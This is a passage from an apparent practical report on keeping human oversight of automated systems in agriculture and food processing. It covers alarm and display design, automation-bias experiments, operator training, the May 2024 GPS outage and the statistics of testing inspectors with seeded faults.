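Most of the checks described so far begin with a screen or an alarm, so the people who design these strongly influence what operators check. They decide what to show all the time, when to interrupt, how to rank alarms, what evidence to attach, how to show uncertainty, what operators must do before accepting a result, and how they can stop the machine. There is little evidence from farms and food plants on most of these choices, except in barn ventilation, where insurers and courts have recorded how alarms fail. The most useful experiment comes from the US Army, and two others used online participants doing everyday tasks.

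### What to show all the time

An operator reads a display in short glances between other jobs. Szabó, Hushki and colleagues (2017) put eye-tracking glasses on one operator in a parked CLAAS tractor while someone explained the controls (*Operator's behaviour measuring methodology inside off-road vehicle cabin, operator's focusing scheme*). In the 290 seconds they analysed for the dashboard, the operator looked at it 239 times for a total of 100 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds a glance. The operator looked at the air-conditioning switch four times, for less than a second in total.

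That is long enough to see that a bar has left its normal band, but probably too short to compare a fan speed of 1,140 with a limit the driver has to remember, so it makes sense to show each value against its limits and leave out values that nobody would act on. A test with one person in a parked tractor can't show which layout is best. A manufacturer could use the same glasses to compare two layouts over a working day. Szabó and colleagues planned to record five operators for six hours each.

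A permanent display can also discourage checking. A green light may mean that the fans are running, or that the sensor stopped reporting at midnight and its last message was "running". The display should show when each value was last read and turn the value grey when that reading is too old. Even an up-to-date display covers only what its sensors measure, so a driver still has to look back at the implement when the screen shows no problem.

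### When to interrupt

An alarm should interrupt someone if waiting until she next looks at the screen would cost more than the interruption. In symbols, that is when

p × k × t > c

where p is the chance that the alarm is true, k is the loss per hour, t is the number of hours until she would look anyway, and c is the cost of interrupting her.

Suppose a feed conveyor's alarm is right half the time and a stopped conveyor costs $4 an hour. If the farmer will next look in three hours, waiting costs $6 on average, so her phone should ring if an interruption costs her $3. At night she might next look in six hours, which raises the average cost of waiting to $12, but the alarm should still wait if being woken costs her $25 in lost sleep and a slow morning. A ventilation alarm for 50,000 chickens is worth waking her for even if only one in 100 such alarms is real.

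People tend to answer alarms about as often as the alarms turn out to be true, so someone who gets many false alarms may stop answering them. The designer therefore has to remove false alarms without hiding real ones. According to schadenprisma (2014), a German insurance magazine, some barn alarms also measure the temperature of the incoming air, which prevents false alarms in hot weather. But these alarms can miss dangerous heat on hot days, when they matter most. If the alarm sounds only when the barn is 5 °C warmer than the air outside, it will stay silent until the barn reaches 38 °C on a 33 °C afternoon, so it also needs a fixed upper limit.

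People also have to notice the warning in the conditions where they work. Tractor noise cancelled the advantage of touch warnings in the Manitoba experiment, so a farm should test a new alarm with the machinery running.

### Turning 40 alerts into three classes

Suppose the farmer with 140 cows and two milking robots opens her screen and finds 40 alerts listed in order of arrival. There are 21 udder alerts, seven cows overdue for milking, five incomplete milkings, five maintenance notices, one stopped robot and, at number 33 on the list, one milk tank that isn't cooling.

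A ranked version could look like this.

| Class | Alerts | What she does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now (2) | Stopped robot; tank not cooling | Answers the phone and goes to the machine | 15 minutes |
| This morning (21) | 7 overdue cows; 5 incomplete milkings; 9 new udder alerts | Fetches or examines each cow and looks at her milk | Noon |
| In turn (17) | 12 repeated udder alerts; 5 maintenance notices | Examines four of the cows a day; reads the notices on Fridays | Three days for a cow, a week for a notice |

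Only alerts in the top class make the phone ring. If the person called doesn't answer within five minutes, the system calls someone else. A cow with several alerts should appear once, in the highest class among them. A repeated alert moves up if something changes, for example if the cow's yield drops or she stops eating.

Hiding the lowest class of alerts altogether could conceal cows with clinical mastitis. Based on the Bavarian figures in the livestock section, about three of the 21 cows with udder alerts would have it. In the Dutch project described there, nine of the 39 clinical cases were among repeated alerts. If the share is the same here, hiding the repeated alerts would conceal about 0.7 cases on an average day, although the same cow might be counted on several days. If the farmer instead examines four of the 12 cows each day, none waits more than three days.

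Hiding the class would also conceal trends. If the number of repeated alerts doubled within a week, a sensor might be drifting or an infection might be spreading through the herd. The screen should therefore show how many alerts are in the class, even when the list is closed.

Alert rankings tend to become less useful over time, because after every missed case someone will want to move that kind of alert to the top, and eventually too many alerts trigger a phone call. A good rule is that an alert belongs in the top class only if the farm can name something a person must do within 15 minutes. To check whether the new list works, the farm can compare how many alerts staff followed up on time before and after the change.

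### What evidence to attach

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested how much of its reasoning a machine should show. Participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a city while watching for hostile targets and reading messages from a commander. A software agent suggested 18 route changes over three half-hour missions, six of them wrong. One group saw only the suggestion, another also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the reason and how old the information was.

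The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 60 people each time. In the first, participants' maps showed possible dangers only on their current route. In the second, the maps also showed possible dangers on the route the agent suggested. The table gives the average number of wrong suggestions, out of six, that participants accepted. The last column is derived from the study's other scores.

| What the agent showed | Map of current route only | Map of both routes |
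|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | 3.25 | 1.05 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 1.50 |

With the poorer map, participants accepted almost two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions when they were given the reason. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had seen no reasons. The reason probably helped because participants could compare it with the commander's messages, some of which contradicted the agent.

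Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the age created ambiguity. This is plausible, because a participant who learns that a report is four hours old still has to decide whether that is too old. In the second experiment, the group that saw the age also spotted fewer targets than the group that saw only the reason (40 against 48), a difference of borderline statistical significance.

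The better map helped about as much as the reasons did. Participants who saw no reasons accepted 3.25 wrong suggestions with the poorer map and only about one with the better map. The two maps were tested in separate experiments with different people, so this comparison is weaker than the one between groups in the same experiment. But it suggests that designers who can fit one more item on the screen should consider showing more of the situation instead of more of the machine's reasoning.

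Even with the better map, people did only slightly better than if they had accepted every suggestion. They made the right decision about 13 times in 18, and accepting everything would have been right 12 times. They also rejected between three and four of the 12 correct suggestions.

Participants who accepted a wrong suggestion may have checked the evidence and misjudged it rather than been complacent, so Wright and colleagues also timed the decisions. In the second experiment, people who saw the reason but not the age took longer to accept wrong suggestions than to reject them. The researchers concluded that the wrong acceptances were mostly errors of judgement, although the difference in time could be due to chance. In the first experiment, they had also told participants that the suggested route was at least as safe as the original, which made it more reasonable to accept a doubtful suggestion.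 People may be more careful in a barn, where a wrong alert can lead to needless antibiotics.

Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from AI. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. The European Data Protection Supervisor lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a flawed assumption, but also recommends that systems explain their decisions.

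Both positions make sense if the value of an explanation depends on whether the operator can check it. With the alert "left rear quarter, conductivity 35% above the others", the farmer knows which teat to draw milk from, whereas "pattern typical of mastitis" sounds informed but gives the farmer nothing specific to check. A picture can mislead in the same way, because it may have played no part in the decision. The greenhouse robot, for example, chose zones equally well without its camera image.

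### How to show doubt

The simplest way to express uncertainty is to show how often similar alerts were right on the same farm. "Five of the last 20 alerts like this were for sick cows" is easier to use than a confidence score of 0.83, which may be based on other herds. The farm can also test the scores against its own results. If the software gave each of 50 alerts an 80% chance of being right and only 30 were, the true share of correct alerts is probably between 46% and 74%. The scores are therefore too high, and the display should use the farm's own record instead.

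This record has the weakness described earlier, that people who skip alerts never learn which ones were true. If a farmer ignores half of her alerts, the display should count only the ones she followed up, and she should follow up a few of the others at random.

A display that shows the age of a reading also needs to show a rule for acting on it, or the farmer will have the same difficulty as the Army's participants. "Last reading six hours ago" leaves her to guess what to do, so the display should instead read "No reading for six hours, so examine this cow."

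Displaying the software's uncertainty doesn't help when the software is wrong but confident. EDPS also lists as flawed the assumption that systems will hand over to a person when they encounter something unusual. A fruit grader that marks doubtful apples for an inspector may give a diseased apple a high score as sound fruit if the disease was not in its training data. If the inspector treats the absence of a mark as proof that an apple is sound, she will check unmarked fruit less carefully, so the plant also needs random checks of that fruit.

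### What the operator must do before accepting

Many systems ask the operator to press a button to confirm that she has seen an alert, but pressing it is poor evidence that she has checked the alert. In the first Army experiment, participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge each suggestion. They all acknowledged every one, yet the group that saw no reasons for the suggestions accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

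A stronger method is to have the operator record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. This works because she has to examine the item first and can't look only for evidence that supports the machine's judgement. The closest evidence to a packing line comes from the circuit-board experiment described earlier, in which students missed more defects when they checked after a robot than when they worked alone.

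In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos used an online experiment with 199 people to test ways of reducing over-reliance on AI. Participants tried to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

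That dislike matters more in a plant than in an experiment, because staff will look for a way around a step that annoys them. If an inspector has to enter an answer before she sees the camera's result, she can save time by entering "sound" every time and then copying the camera's result. She may also become attached to her first answer and reject a correct result.

Committing first takes time as well. If it adds ten seconds to a 40-second review, a reviewer's output falls from 90 items an hour to 72, and a plant with 300 flagged items an hour needs five reviewers instead of four. The plant could use the method on a random tenth of items and still need only four. The other items would get less protection, so for serious hazards the plant should pay for the fifth reviewer.

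When the operator has to know what the machine found, as a farmer does when she fetches a flagged cow, the system can require evidence that didn't come from the machine. For example, the screen might accept "treat" only after she has entered the cow's temperature and what the milk looked like. These fields should start empty, because if they defaulted to "38.5 °C, normal", farmers would soon leave the defaults in place and the records would show sick cows as healthy.

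### Making it easy to stop

A sprayer with a 36-metre boom moving at 12 km/h covers 120 square metres a second. If the operator needs 20 seconds to find the stop command in a menu, the machine will have sprayed almost a quarter of a hectare by then. One of the flawed assumptions EDPS lists is that operators have suitable means of overriding a system. A farm can test this assumption by timing how long an operator takes to stop the sprayer.

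The stop control should always be in the same place and work without a password. The operator can enter a reason afterwards. Restarting should take more steps than stopping, since a needless stop usually does little harm. Easy stopping makes accidental stops more likely, so the log should show these separately. Otherwise a manager may conclude that the machine is unreliable or that the operator is nervous.

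Some machines, such as barn ventilation fans, are dangerous to stop. According to The Canadian Press' *Intruder shut off barn's ventilation fans, killing 10,000 chickens* (2026), someone broke into a poultry barn near Lunenburg, Nova Scotia, one Friday night in July 2026 and switched off the fans on one floor. The temperature there reached 37 °C by the next morning, and workers who arrived about 12 hours after the break-in smelled the dead birds as they approached. The article doesn't mention an alarm. The birds on the other floor were unharmed, so the barn presumably still had power, and an alarm that detects only power cuts would not have gone off.

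Switching off life-supporting equipment should therefore set off an alarm, unless someone has marked the room as empty. But the farmer may forget to remove the mark when new animals arrive. schadenprisma recommends alarm units that display which inputs are switched off. The farm should also make checking that display part of restocking.

### From the sensor to a person who acts

All these choices are useless if the alarm never reaches anyone. When barn ventilation fails, many things have to work quickly. On a warm day in a crowded barn, animals can start dying within minutes, according to schadenprisma. German law, as quoted by LAVES, the food safety office of Lower Saxony, requires the same backup ventilation and alarm as the EU directive.

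If a storm cuts the power to a pig barn at night, the fans stop. An alarm that relies on a temperature sensor won't sound until the barn has warmed up, and harmful gases may have accumulated by then. schadenprisma advises connecting the alarm to the motor protection switches and circuit breakers so that the failure itself triggers it.

The alarm unit now runs on its battery, and it will not sound if the battery is dead. Most manufacturers recommend replacing the battery every two years, but farmers often leave it longer.

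If it works, the unit calls the farmer. A landline call also needs backup power for the farm's telephone system, and a mobile call needs a signal, which the storm may have knocked out too. In one insurance case, a wiring fault had disabled the alarm's priority on the line, and a handset that someone hadn't hung up properly blocked the call. schadenprisma accepts text messages only as a supplement to a call, because they can arrive late or go unnoticed.

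Someone then has to answer the alarm, get to the barn and know what to do. The farmer may be on holiday, and her relief worker may never have opened the emergency flaps. The generator may be in a shed behind other machinery.

If each of an alarm's five links (detection, battery, signal, person and action) works 95% of the time, and they fail independently, the whole chain works only 77% of the time. Regular tests improve this by shortening the time a fault stays hidden. Suppose batteries fail once every four years on average. With a yearly test, a dead battery goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the alarm has no working battery about 12% of the time. A weekly test cuts this to about 0.2%.

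schadenprisma recommends a test alarm every week and after every thunderstorm, but says that many farms skip it. Some farmers argue that the alarm goes off often enough to prove that it works. A false alarm on an ordinary day proves only that it works on mains power. Pressing the test button may prove no more than that. In another insurance case, an installer had wired the horn to the mains instead of the battery. The horn sounded in every test and failed when the power did.

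Each link therefore needs a test that would actually reveal its fault.

| Link | Possible fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The alarm misses stopped fans, or its limit is too high | Switch off a fan; warm the sensor beside a thermometer and note when the alarm sounds |
| Battery | Too old, or not connected to the horn | Cut the mains supply to the alarm and let it sound |
| Signal | Blocked line, no reception, telephone system without power | With the mains still off, let the alarm call the person on duty |
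| Person | Asleep, off site or not on the call list | Test without warning and time how long she takes to reach the barn |
| Action | Nobody knows how to open the flaps or start the generator | Have the relief worker do both; run the generator under load twice a year |

Someone should stand in the barn during the tests, ready to restore the ventilation.

It is unclear how often such alarms fail. *Red de dieren uit de beerput* (2026), by the Dutch campaign group Animal Rights, calls for a central register of barn accidents, including suffocation after ventilation failures. Without one, the evidence comes from insurance claims, news reports and prosecutions, which leave out failures that somebody noticed in time.

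Several failures combined on a warm afternoon in May 2020 in a Leicestershire shed holding some 50,000 chickens. According to FarmingUK's report of the court hearing, a computer malfunctioned, the side inlets closed while the birds rested, and the tunnel ventilation failed to open, which sealed the shed. The alarm sounded at 37 °C, although investigators said its limit should have been 27 °C. The relief manager had left the site for a break. The farm manager, who was on leave but lived there, came to help, but 27,249 birds were dead by the time staff got in. The company that ran the farm pleaded guilty to four animal welfare charges, and the judge fined it £44,000.

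Warming the sensor beside a thermometer would have exposed the wrong limit, because the alarm would have stayed silent at 27 °C and at 30 °C. Pressing a test button would not have exposed it, because the horn worked. If the shed was warming by half a degree a minute, the extra ten degrees delayed the alarm by 20 minutes.

FarmingUK doesn't explain why the limit was 37 °C. Chicks need about 28 °C in their first days, so a farm has to set the alarm above that, and the limit can end up too high if nobody lowers it as the birds grow. A designer can prevent this by making the system keep the alarm a few degrees above the target temperature for the birds' age. An alarm that sounded whenever all the openings were closed would have given even more warning.

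The council's investigators also found that the farm had too few staff and that the staff didn't know what to do in time. Six months earlier, a government vet had raised concerns about staffing and the lack of a ventilation plan. An unannounced test during the relief manager's shift could have shown the company the same problems before the birds died.

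## Training operators and testing whether they still check

Ordinary training teaches an operator to work the controls without getting hurt. *Safe Tractor Operations*, by Gorucu, Lehtola and Brown, provides a checklist that an American farm can keep as a record of a tractor operator's training. The record shows that the operator once knew how to run the tractor, but not whether she would notice a planter sowing in the wrong place.

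### What training has to add

Someone who oversees an automated system has to know its limits, how it usually fails, how to check its output, and when they are allowed to stop it.

| What to teach | Milking robot | Satellite-guided planter | X-ray machine on a fish line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Sensors can't measure milk from a cow that stays away | The planter's position is only as accurate as the satellite signal | Some bones are barely denser than the fish |
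| Typical failures | Many false udder alerts, and a few ill cows with no alert | Rows shift sideways while the screen looks normal | Thin bones pass |
| How to verify | Draw some milk and look at it | Measure the gap between two passes | Open random packs by hand |
| When to stop | The arm keeps missing teats | The gap is wrong | The machine misses a test piece |

Trainees learn to stop the machine best by doing it. In the first week, a manager can ask the trainee to stop it whenever she thinks it necessary, and then support her even if the stop was needless. Operators who have seen colleagues get into trouble for lost time put little trust in a written right to stop.

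### Practising with a system that fails

People rarely learn from experience how a reliable system fails, so trainers have to stage failures. A presentation from the US National Academies gives the example of a failure so rare that the typical user never encounters it.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a test of this idea. It analysed data from 23 engineering students who supervised the simulated air supply of a spacecraft while doing two small side tasks. An automated aid reported and diagnosed faults. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During practice, the aid reported all ten faults to about half of the students but silently missed two of the ten for the others. The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and finally gave one wrong diagnosis.

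| | Warned only | Warned, and met misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Both groups had heard the same warning, so the warning alone evidently did little. Most of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the first miss, but they did much better at the second. Staged failures may therefore teach people what they would learn from the first real failure, without the loss it would cause. The groups were small, though, and the 18% was only two people.

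Practising with faults that the aid missed reduced omission errors but not commission errors. The aid's diagnoses had always been right during practice, and the students apparently judged its alarms and its diagnoses separately. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory that found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing.

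People seem less likely to follow an aid's wrong diagnosis if it has already given them one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students work with a similar aid. For half of them, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. After five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure followed it (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (5%). Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

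The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that, because two students still followed the wrong advice after experiencing a failure, but the drop from nine students to two is a useful improvement. It is less clear how long the benefit lasts, because the students worked for about two hours at most, while a farmer may go a year between failures. The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and then partly recovered, so it makes sense to repeat the exercise, perhaps at the start of each season.

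On a dairy farm, a trainer could add a healthy cow to a relief worker's alert list and see whether she checks the milk before giving the cow a drug. The trainer could also show her a cow with clots in her milk that the robot didn't flag. A trainee needs both exercises because the first deals with commission errors and the second with omission errors. Afterwards, the trainer should say how often the robot really makes each kind of mistake. Otherwise, a trainee who sees it miss two cases in ten during practice may conclude that it misses a fifth of all cases.

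### The Aberdeen checklist for tractor drivers

The University of Aberdeen's *Situation awareness in tractors* summarises an online survey in which UK farmers described what a tractor driver has to keep track of. They named the instruments in the cab, the state of the implement and the surroundings, and said blind spots and tiredness made it harder to keep track of them.

The researchers turned the answers into a checklist. Irwin, Tone and Lipan (2019), in *Driver Situation Awareness Checklist*, advise farms to pin it up in the cab or on a wall and go through it at the start of each day or job. If a driver marks an activity "no-go", work stops until someone has dealt with the risk. The web version, the University of Aberdeen's *SA Checklist*, has 12 items on visibility (such as dirty windows), the route (power lines), the driver's condition (lack of sleep) and the task (unfamiliar implements),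 but none concerns automation.

The University of Aberdeen's *Thinking ahead of the tractor* supports the checklist by citing aviation and healthcare, where checklists have improved safety. This is weak support for a farm checklist, because flight crews and surgical teams go through their lists together, while a farmer working alone can tick 12 boxes without checking anything. None of the university's material on the checklist reports a test of whether drivers who use it notice more or have fewer accidents.

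Deaths are too rare for a trial on a few farms to show whether the checklist prevents them. Irwin and colleagues report 33 deaths in UK farming in 2017/18, six of them involving a moving farm vehicle. In a practical trial, researchers could fold back a mirror or remove a safety pin on a parked tractor and see whether drivers with the checklist find the problem more often than those without it.

The guide lets farms modify the checklist. A farm with automatic steering could add questions about whether the position on the screen matches a known point in the field and whether the driver could finish the job if the signal failed.

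### Losing the skill to take over

An article in Choices, an American magazine on farm and food economics, raises the concern that people who only supervise machines lose the ability to do the work themselves. Its example is airline pilots, who start with excellent flying skills but struggle to keep them fresh because automated systems do so much of the flying. It extends this concern to whole industries. In a survey of sugar factory personnel in Louisiana, about 78% reported careers of 20 years or more. Developers of automation need these people's knowledge, and the industry isn't replacing them fast enough with younger workers.

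The article makes an argument but reports no test of whether people on automated farms or in food plants do worse by hand than they used to. The pooled experiments described earlier found that people performed worse when highly automated systems failed, but those experiments mostly used laboratory tasks, so they are poor evidence about whether a farmer forgets something she did every day for 20 years. A worker hired after the robots arrived may be a bigger concern, because she never learned to milk by hand.

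The usual reply is that new skills replace old ones. *Choices* accepts that technology can produce valuable new skills and recommends designing it to do so. Some old skills also weren't good enough to be worth restoring. *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that digging peanuts with manual steering reduced yields by 11% compared with automatic guidance, and drivers at the time presumably had plenty of practice steering by hand.

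This reply is convincing for skills that a farm no longer needs, but the farm still needs some old skills to check the machine's output or to keep working when it fails. For example, every worker on a dairy farm with robots should be able to recognise abnormal milk. Learning to read the robot's conductivity graphs is useful, but it doesn't give workers evidence that is independent of the robot.

### The solar storm of May 2024

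On 10 May 2024, in the middle of maize planting, the strongest solar storm in 20 years disrupted satellite positioning across the American Midwest. It was an unplanned test of whether thousands of farms could fall back on manual operation. According to Griffin and colleagues, farms reported about four hours of poor signal that afternoon and evening, with lingering effects for two days. Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* gives position errors of up to 70 metres in the central states and a peak lasting about six hours.

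Many farms could not keep planting during the May 2024 GPS outage, often because of their equipment. Michigan Farm News' *Will the May 10 GPS outage affect farm profitability?* (2024) reports that some growers paused while others carried on by eye and with row markers, arms on the planter that scratch a line in the soil for the driver to follow. But satellite guidance made these markers unnecessary, and manufacturers then built much wider planters without them. Steering practice would not have helped the O'Connor family in Minnesota, whose tractor, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026), has no switch for planting manually.

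Farmers also had trouble working out what was wrong. Many initially suspected a mechanical fault, according to MPR News. Patrick O'Connor says he wasn't sure at first, then went online and saw other people's reports (Wurzer and Younger, 2024, *Northern lights solar storm interrupted tractor GPS system, halting planting*).

The first backup also failed for some of them. Precise guidance relies on a correction signal from a local base station or a satellite. A John Deere dealer texted customers to switch from the base-station signal to the satellite one. The next morning, according to Precision Farming Dealer, the dealer wrote that the storm had probably made the satellite signal very inaccurate too. The advice had some basis, since Griffin and colleagues report that some satellite corrections stayed accurate enough for planting. But both signals depended on the same disturbed upper atmosphere,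 so neither was a fully independent backup for the other.

Some farmers may not have noticed the failure. The president of a company that installs guidance equipment told Iowa Capital Dispatch (2024) that most of his customers had stopped planting, but warned that drivers who steered by hand while the satellite system controlled the seed might have missed the problem, leaving overlapping rows and strips without seed. A reader of Strip-Till Farmer described a neighbour who relied on automatic steering and, to the reader's surprise, hadn't noticed that his field edge was out by four rows, or about three metres. One reader's comment is weak evidence, but a look at the field boundary would reveal this kind of error.

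The effects could continue for months. The John Deere dealer also warned that rows planted during the storm would not match the guidance lines stored for later spraying and harvesting (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

### What the storm cost, and when to keep planting

News reports put the losses at between about $500 million and more than $1 billion. High Plains Journal's *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* (2025) gives $565 million. These figures come largely from one economist, Terry Griffin of Kansas State University, who calculated them with a model because nobody had counted the delayed acres. In their full report, Griffin and colleagues give a range of $69.6 million to $1.7 billion. The range is so wide partly because they didn't know how many farms had vulnerable equipment, so they assumed that between 25% and 75% of those with satellite guidance did.

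On a single farm, a 12-row planter covers about 15.9 acres an hour, so a four-hour stop delays planting on 63.6 acres. At the average Illinois yield of 203 bushels an acre and a price of $4 a bushel, the full crop on those acres would be worth about $51,600. Planting them a week late costs 4% of that, or about $2,100, and planting them three weeks late costs 24%, or about $12,400. If the farmer can make up the lost hours in the same week, the delay costs nothing.

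A farmer can use these percentages to decide whether to keep planting by hand, which is worthwhile if the crooked rows, gaps and wasted seed would cost less than the delay. A farmer who is well ahead of schedule should probably stop, while one with three more weeks of planting to do could accept quite poor rows. Slides on AgManager.info describe the same choice for peanuts, where a grower can dig without precise guidance and accept the 11% loss, or wait and bear the cost of the delay.

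Griffin says in High Plains Journal that such storms may become more common than farmers expect. John Deere, which sells newer receivers, attributes the trouble to older ones in *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm*. According to MPR News in June 2026, experts say there have been no widespread upgrades since the storm.

### A fallback drill

A farm can rehearse a positioning failure before the season, in an empty field with no seed in the planter. Griffin, Thompson and Porter say that a storm can degrade a receiver's accuracy from a few inches to several feet, or leave it unable to find its position. The drill should include both a small error and a complete loss of position.

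1. Without telling the driver, the trainer shifts the stored guidance line by a metre. The trainer notes how many passes the driver makes before she notices.
2. The trainer disconnects the receiver. The driver stops and finds out whether the fault is in her tractor or everywhere, by checking the cable, calling a neighbour and looking for a solar storm warning. farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* (2024) also advises farmers to establish this first.
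3. She decides whether to wait or continue, using costs that the farm worked out over the winter.
4. She drives two passes by hand, with the automatic row shut-off disabled, and measures the gap between them.
5. She writes down the field, the rows and the time, so that nobody later trusts the stored lines there.
6. Before she switches automatic steering back on, she parks beside a post whose position the farm has recorded and compares it with the screen.

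If step 4 is impossible, as it would have been on the O'Connors' tractor, the farm learns in March that its only fallback is to wait.

A drill can also show that the backup for milking robots is inadequate. Suppose the farm with 140 cows has kept one portable milking machine and each cow takes ten minutes. Milking the whole herd once would take more than 23 hours. The farm needs an agreement with a neighbour who has a parlour, or a repair contract with a guaranteed response time, and the drill should include calling the neighbour or the repair company.

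Nobody can safely do the job of a milk pasteuriser's automatic valve by hand, so the plant has to stop if the valve fails. A drill for this failure tests whether staff know where to put the incoming milk. If 10,000 litres arrive every hour and the tanks have room for 60,000, staff have six hours to repair the valve or turn the tankers away.

### Five measures of oversight

A drill shows only what operators do on one day. A manager can track five measures to find out whether they still check during ordinary work, but each can be misleading.

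| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts checked | Alerts checked against outside evidence, divided by all alerts | A person can look without taking anything in |
| Time to respond | From the alert to the first useful action | A very quick response may mean that she didn't look |
| Overrides that proved right | Correct overrides, divided by all overrides | Someone who overrides only obvious errors scores 100% |
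| Misses found in random samples | Bad items found, divided by passed items re-examined | The second examiner may miss the same items |
| Seeded faults detected | Faults found, divided by faults seeded | Seeded faults may be easier to spot than real ones |

The experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues shows the weakness of the first measure. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, so all five would have counted as perfect checkers in a log of their clicks. Yet four of them seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. This is another reason to have staff enter what they found, as suggested in the section on displays.

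Average response times hide long delays. If a supervisor answers nine alerts in one minute each and the tenth in 51 minutes, her average is six minutes, although no single response took about that long. The manager should look separately at the slowest responses and at the suspiciously fast ones.

As the Spanish police example showed, an override rate means little unless the manager also knows how often the system is wrong. Here are two invented fruit-grading lines, each with 1,000 automatic decisions.

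| | Good grader, attentive inspector | Poor grader, inattentive inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the grader | 20 | 100 |
| Share that the inspector corrects | 100% | 20% |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions left | 0 | 80 |

Each inspector overrides 2% of decisions, and every override is correct. The manager can find out which inspector is accepting wrong decisions by re-examining 100 of the decisions each one accepted. She should find about eight wrong decisions on the second line and none on the first.

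A random sample must contain enough cases to give a useful estimate. The earlier estimate that a machine had passed about 100 diseased carcasses in a year came from re-inspecting one carcass in 20 and finding only four cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 256. To get within about 50% of the true number, the plant would need to find 16 cases, which it could do by re-inspecting one carcass in five. Getting within 20% would take about 100 cases, more than the inspector would find if she re-examined every carcass.

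### How many seeded faults are enough

Seeded faults avoid part of this problem, because the plant knows how many there were. If an inspector misses a share m of them and each trial is independent, the chance that she finds all n is

(1 − m)^n

An inspector who misses 5% of faults has about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of catching all 60 seeded faults. If inspectors do catch all 60, the plant can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. Stricter claims need many more trials.

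| To show that the miss rate is below | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

With one seeded fault per shift and five shifts a week, 60 trials take 12 weeks. Spreading them over six inspectors gives a result sooner, but only for the group as a whole. An inspector who finds all ten of her seeded faults could still have a miss rate of up to 26%.

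A manager also shouldn't treat a single miss as failure. An inspector with a true miss rate of 2%, which may be excellent for the job, would fail a test that requires finding all 60 about 70% of the time. If she misses one of the 60, the plant can still be 95% confident that her true miss rate is below about 8%.

The result applies only to faults like the seeded ones. A plant that seeds blue plastic on Monday mornings learns little about whether the night shift would spot a bone. Seeding also makes faults more common, and the letter-search experiment described earlier found that people notice a larger share of targets when targets are more common. This is a good reason to seed faults, but the measured rate may overstate the share of faults that people catch on a line without seeding.

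### Seeding faults safely in a food plant

A test of inspectors must never put a hazard into food that someone might eat. Metal detector test pieces are a good model because staff can identify and retrieve them.

1. Choose a fault that would be harmless if it escaped, such as a sealed dummy pack with a crooked label. Loose glass and undeclared allergens are never suitable.
2. Mark every dummy pack with a number and a code that a scanner at the end of the line will stop.
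3. Have one person count the packs out and another count them back in.
4. Hold everything from that run until the numbers match, then destroy the dummies.

If the plant puts ten dummy packs on the line and recovers only nine, it should treat the missing one as a real incident. It has to hold and search everything packed since that dummy went on the belt.

When inspectors work from a screen, software can test them by inserting stored pictures of known defects, so there is no test item to remove from the line afterwards. The software should identify each test picture as soon as the inspector has answered, so that she doesn't pull a good pack off the line. On a farm, the trainer can test staff by adding a false alert or leaving a gate unlatched in an empty pen, but should never hide a real alert about an ill animal.

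### Announced tests and fairness to staff

Staff should know that the processing plant introduces faults to test them, but not when. An inspector who expects a test at ten o'clock will look hard then, so the result will reflect what she can do rather than what she normally does.

Comparing the two kinds of test can help explain a poor result. Suppose inspectors find 19 of 20 seeded faults when they know the time of the test and 12 of 20 when they don't. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. They can recognise the faults, so the manager should look at what reduces their attention at other times, such as a second job or a long shift. If they find only 12 in both tests, they probably need better training, better light or a slower line.

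If the timing of tests is secret, an operator who expects them may assume a real fault is a test and respond slowly. Operators should treat every fault as real until the person running the test says otherwise.

Tests can also be used to blame people for conditions they don't control. A plant can reduce this risk by agreeing the programme with staff or their union beforehand, including who sees individual results and how long the plant keeps them. It should compare inspectors only if they were tested on similar faults at similar line speeds and times of day. When an inspector misses a fault, the plant should first show her what she missed and ask what she was doing at the time. Managers who can stop the line should take the same tests.

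Individual scores require particular caution because they are based on so few trials. Two inspectors who each miss 5% of faults will often get different scores over ten trials, with one finding all ten faults and the other nine, so a plant that paid a bonus for the difference would be rewarding luck.
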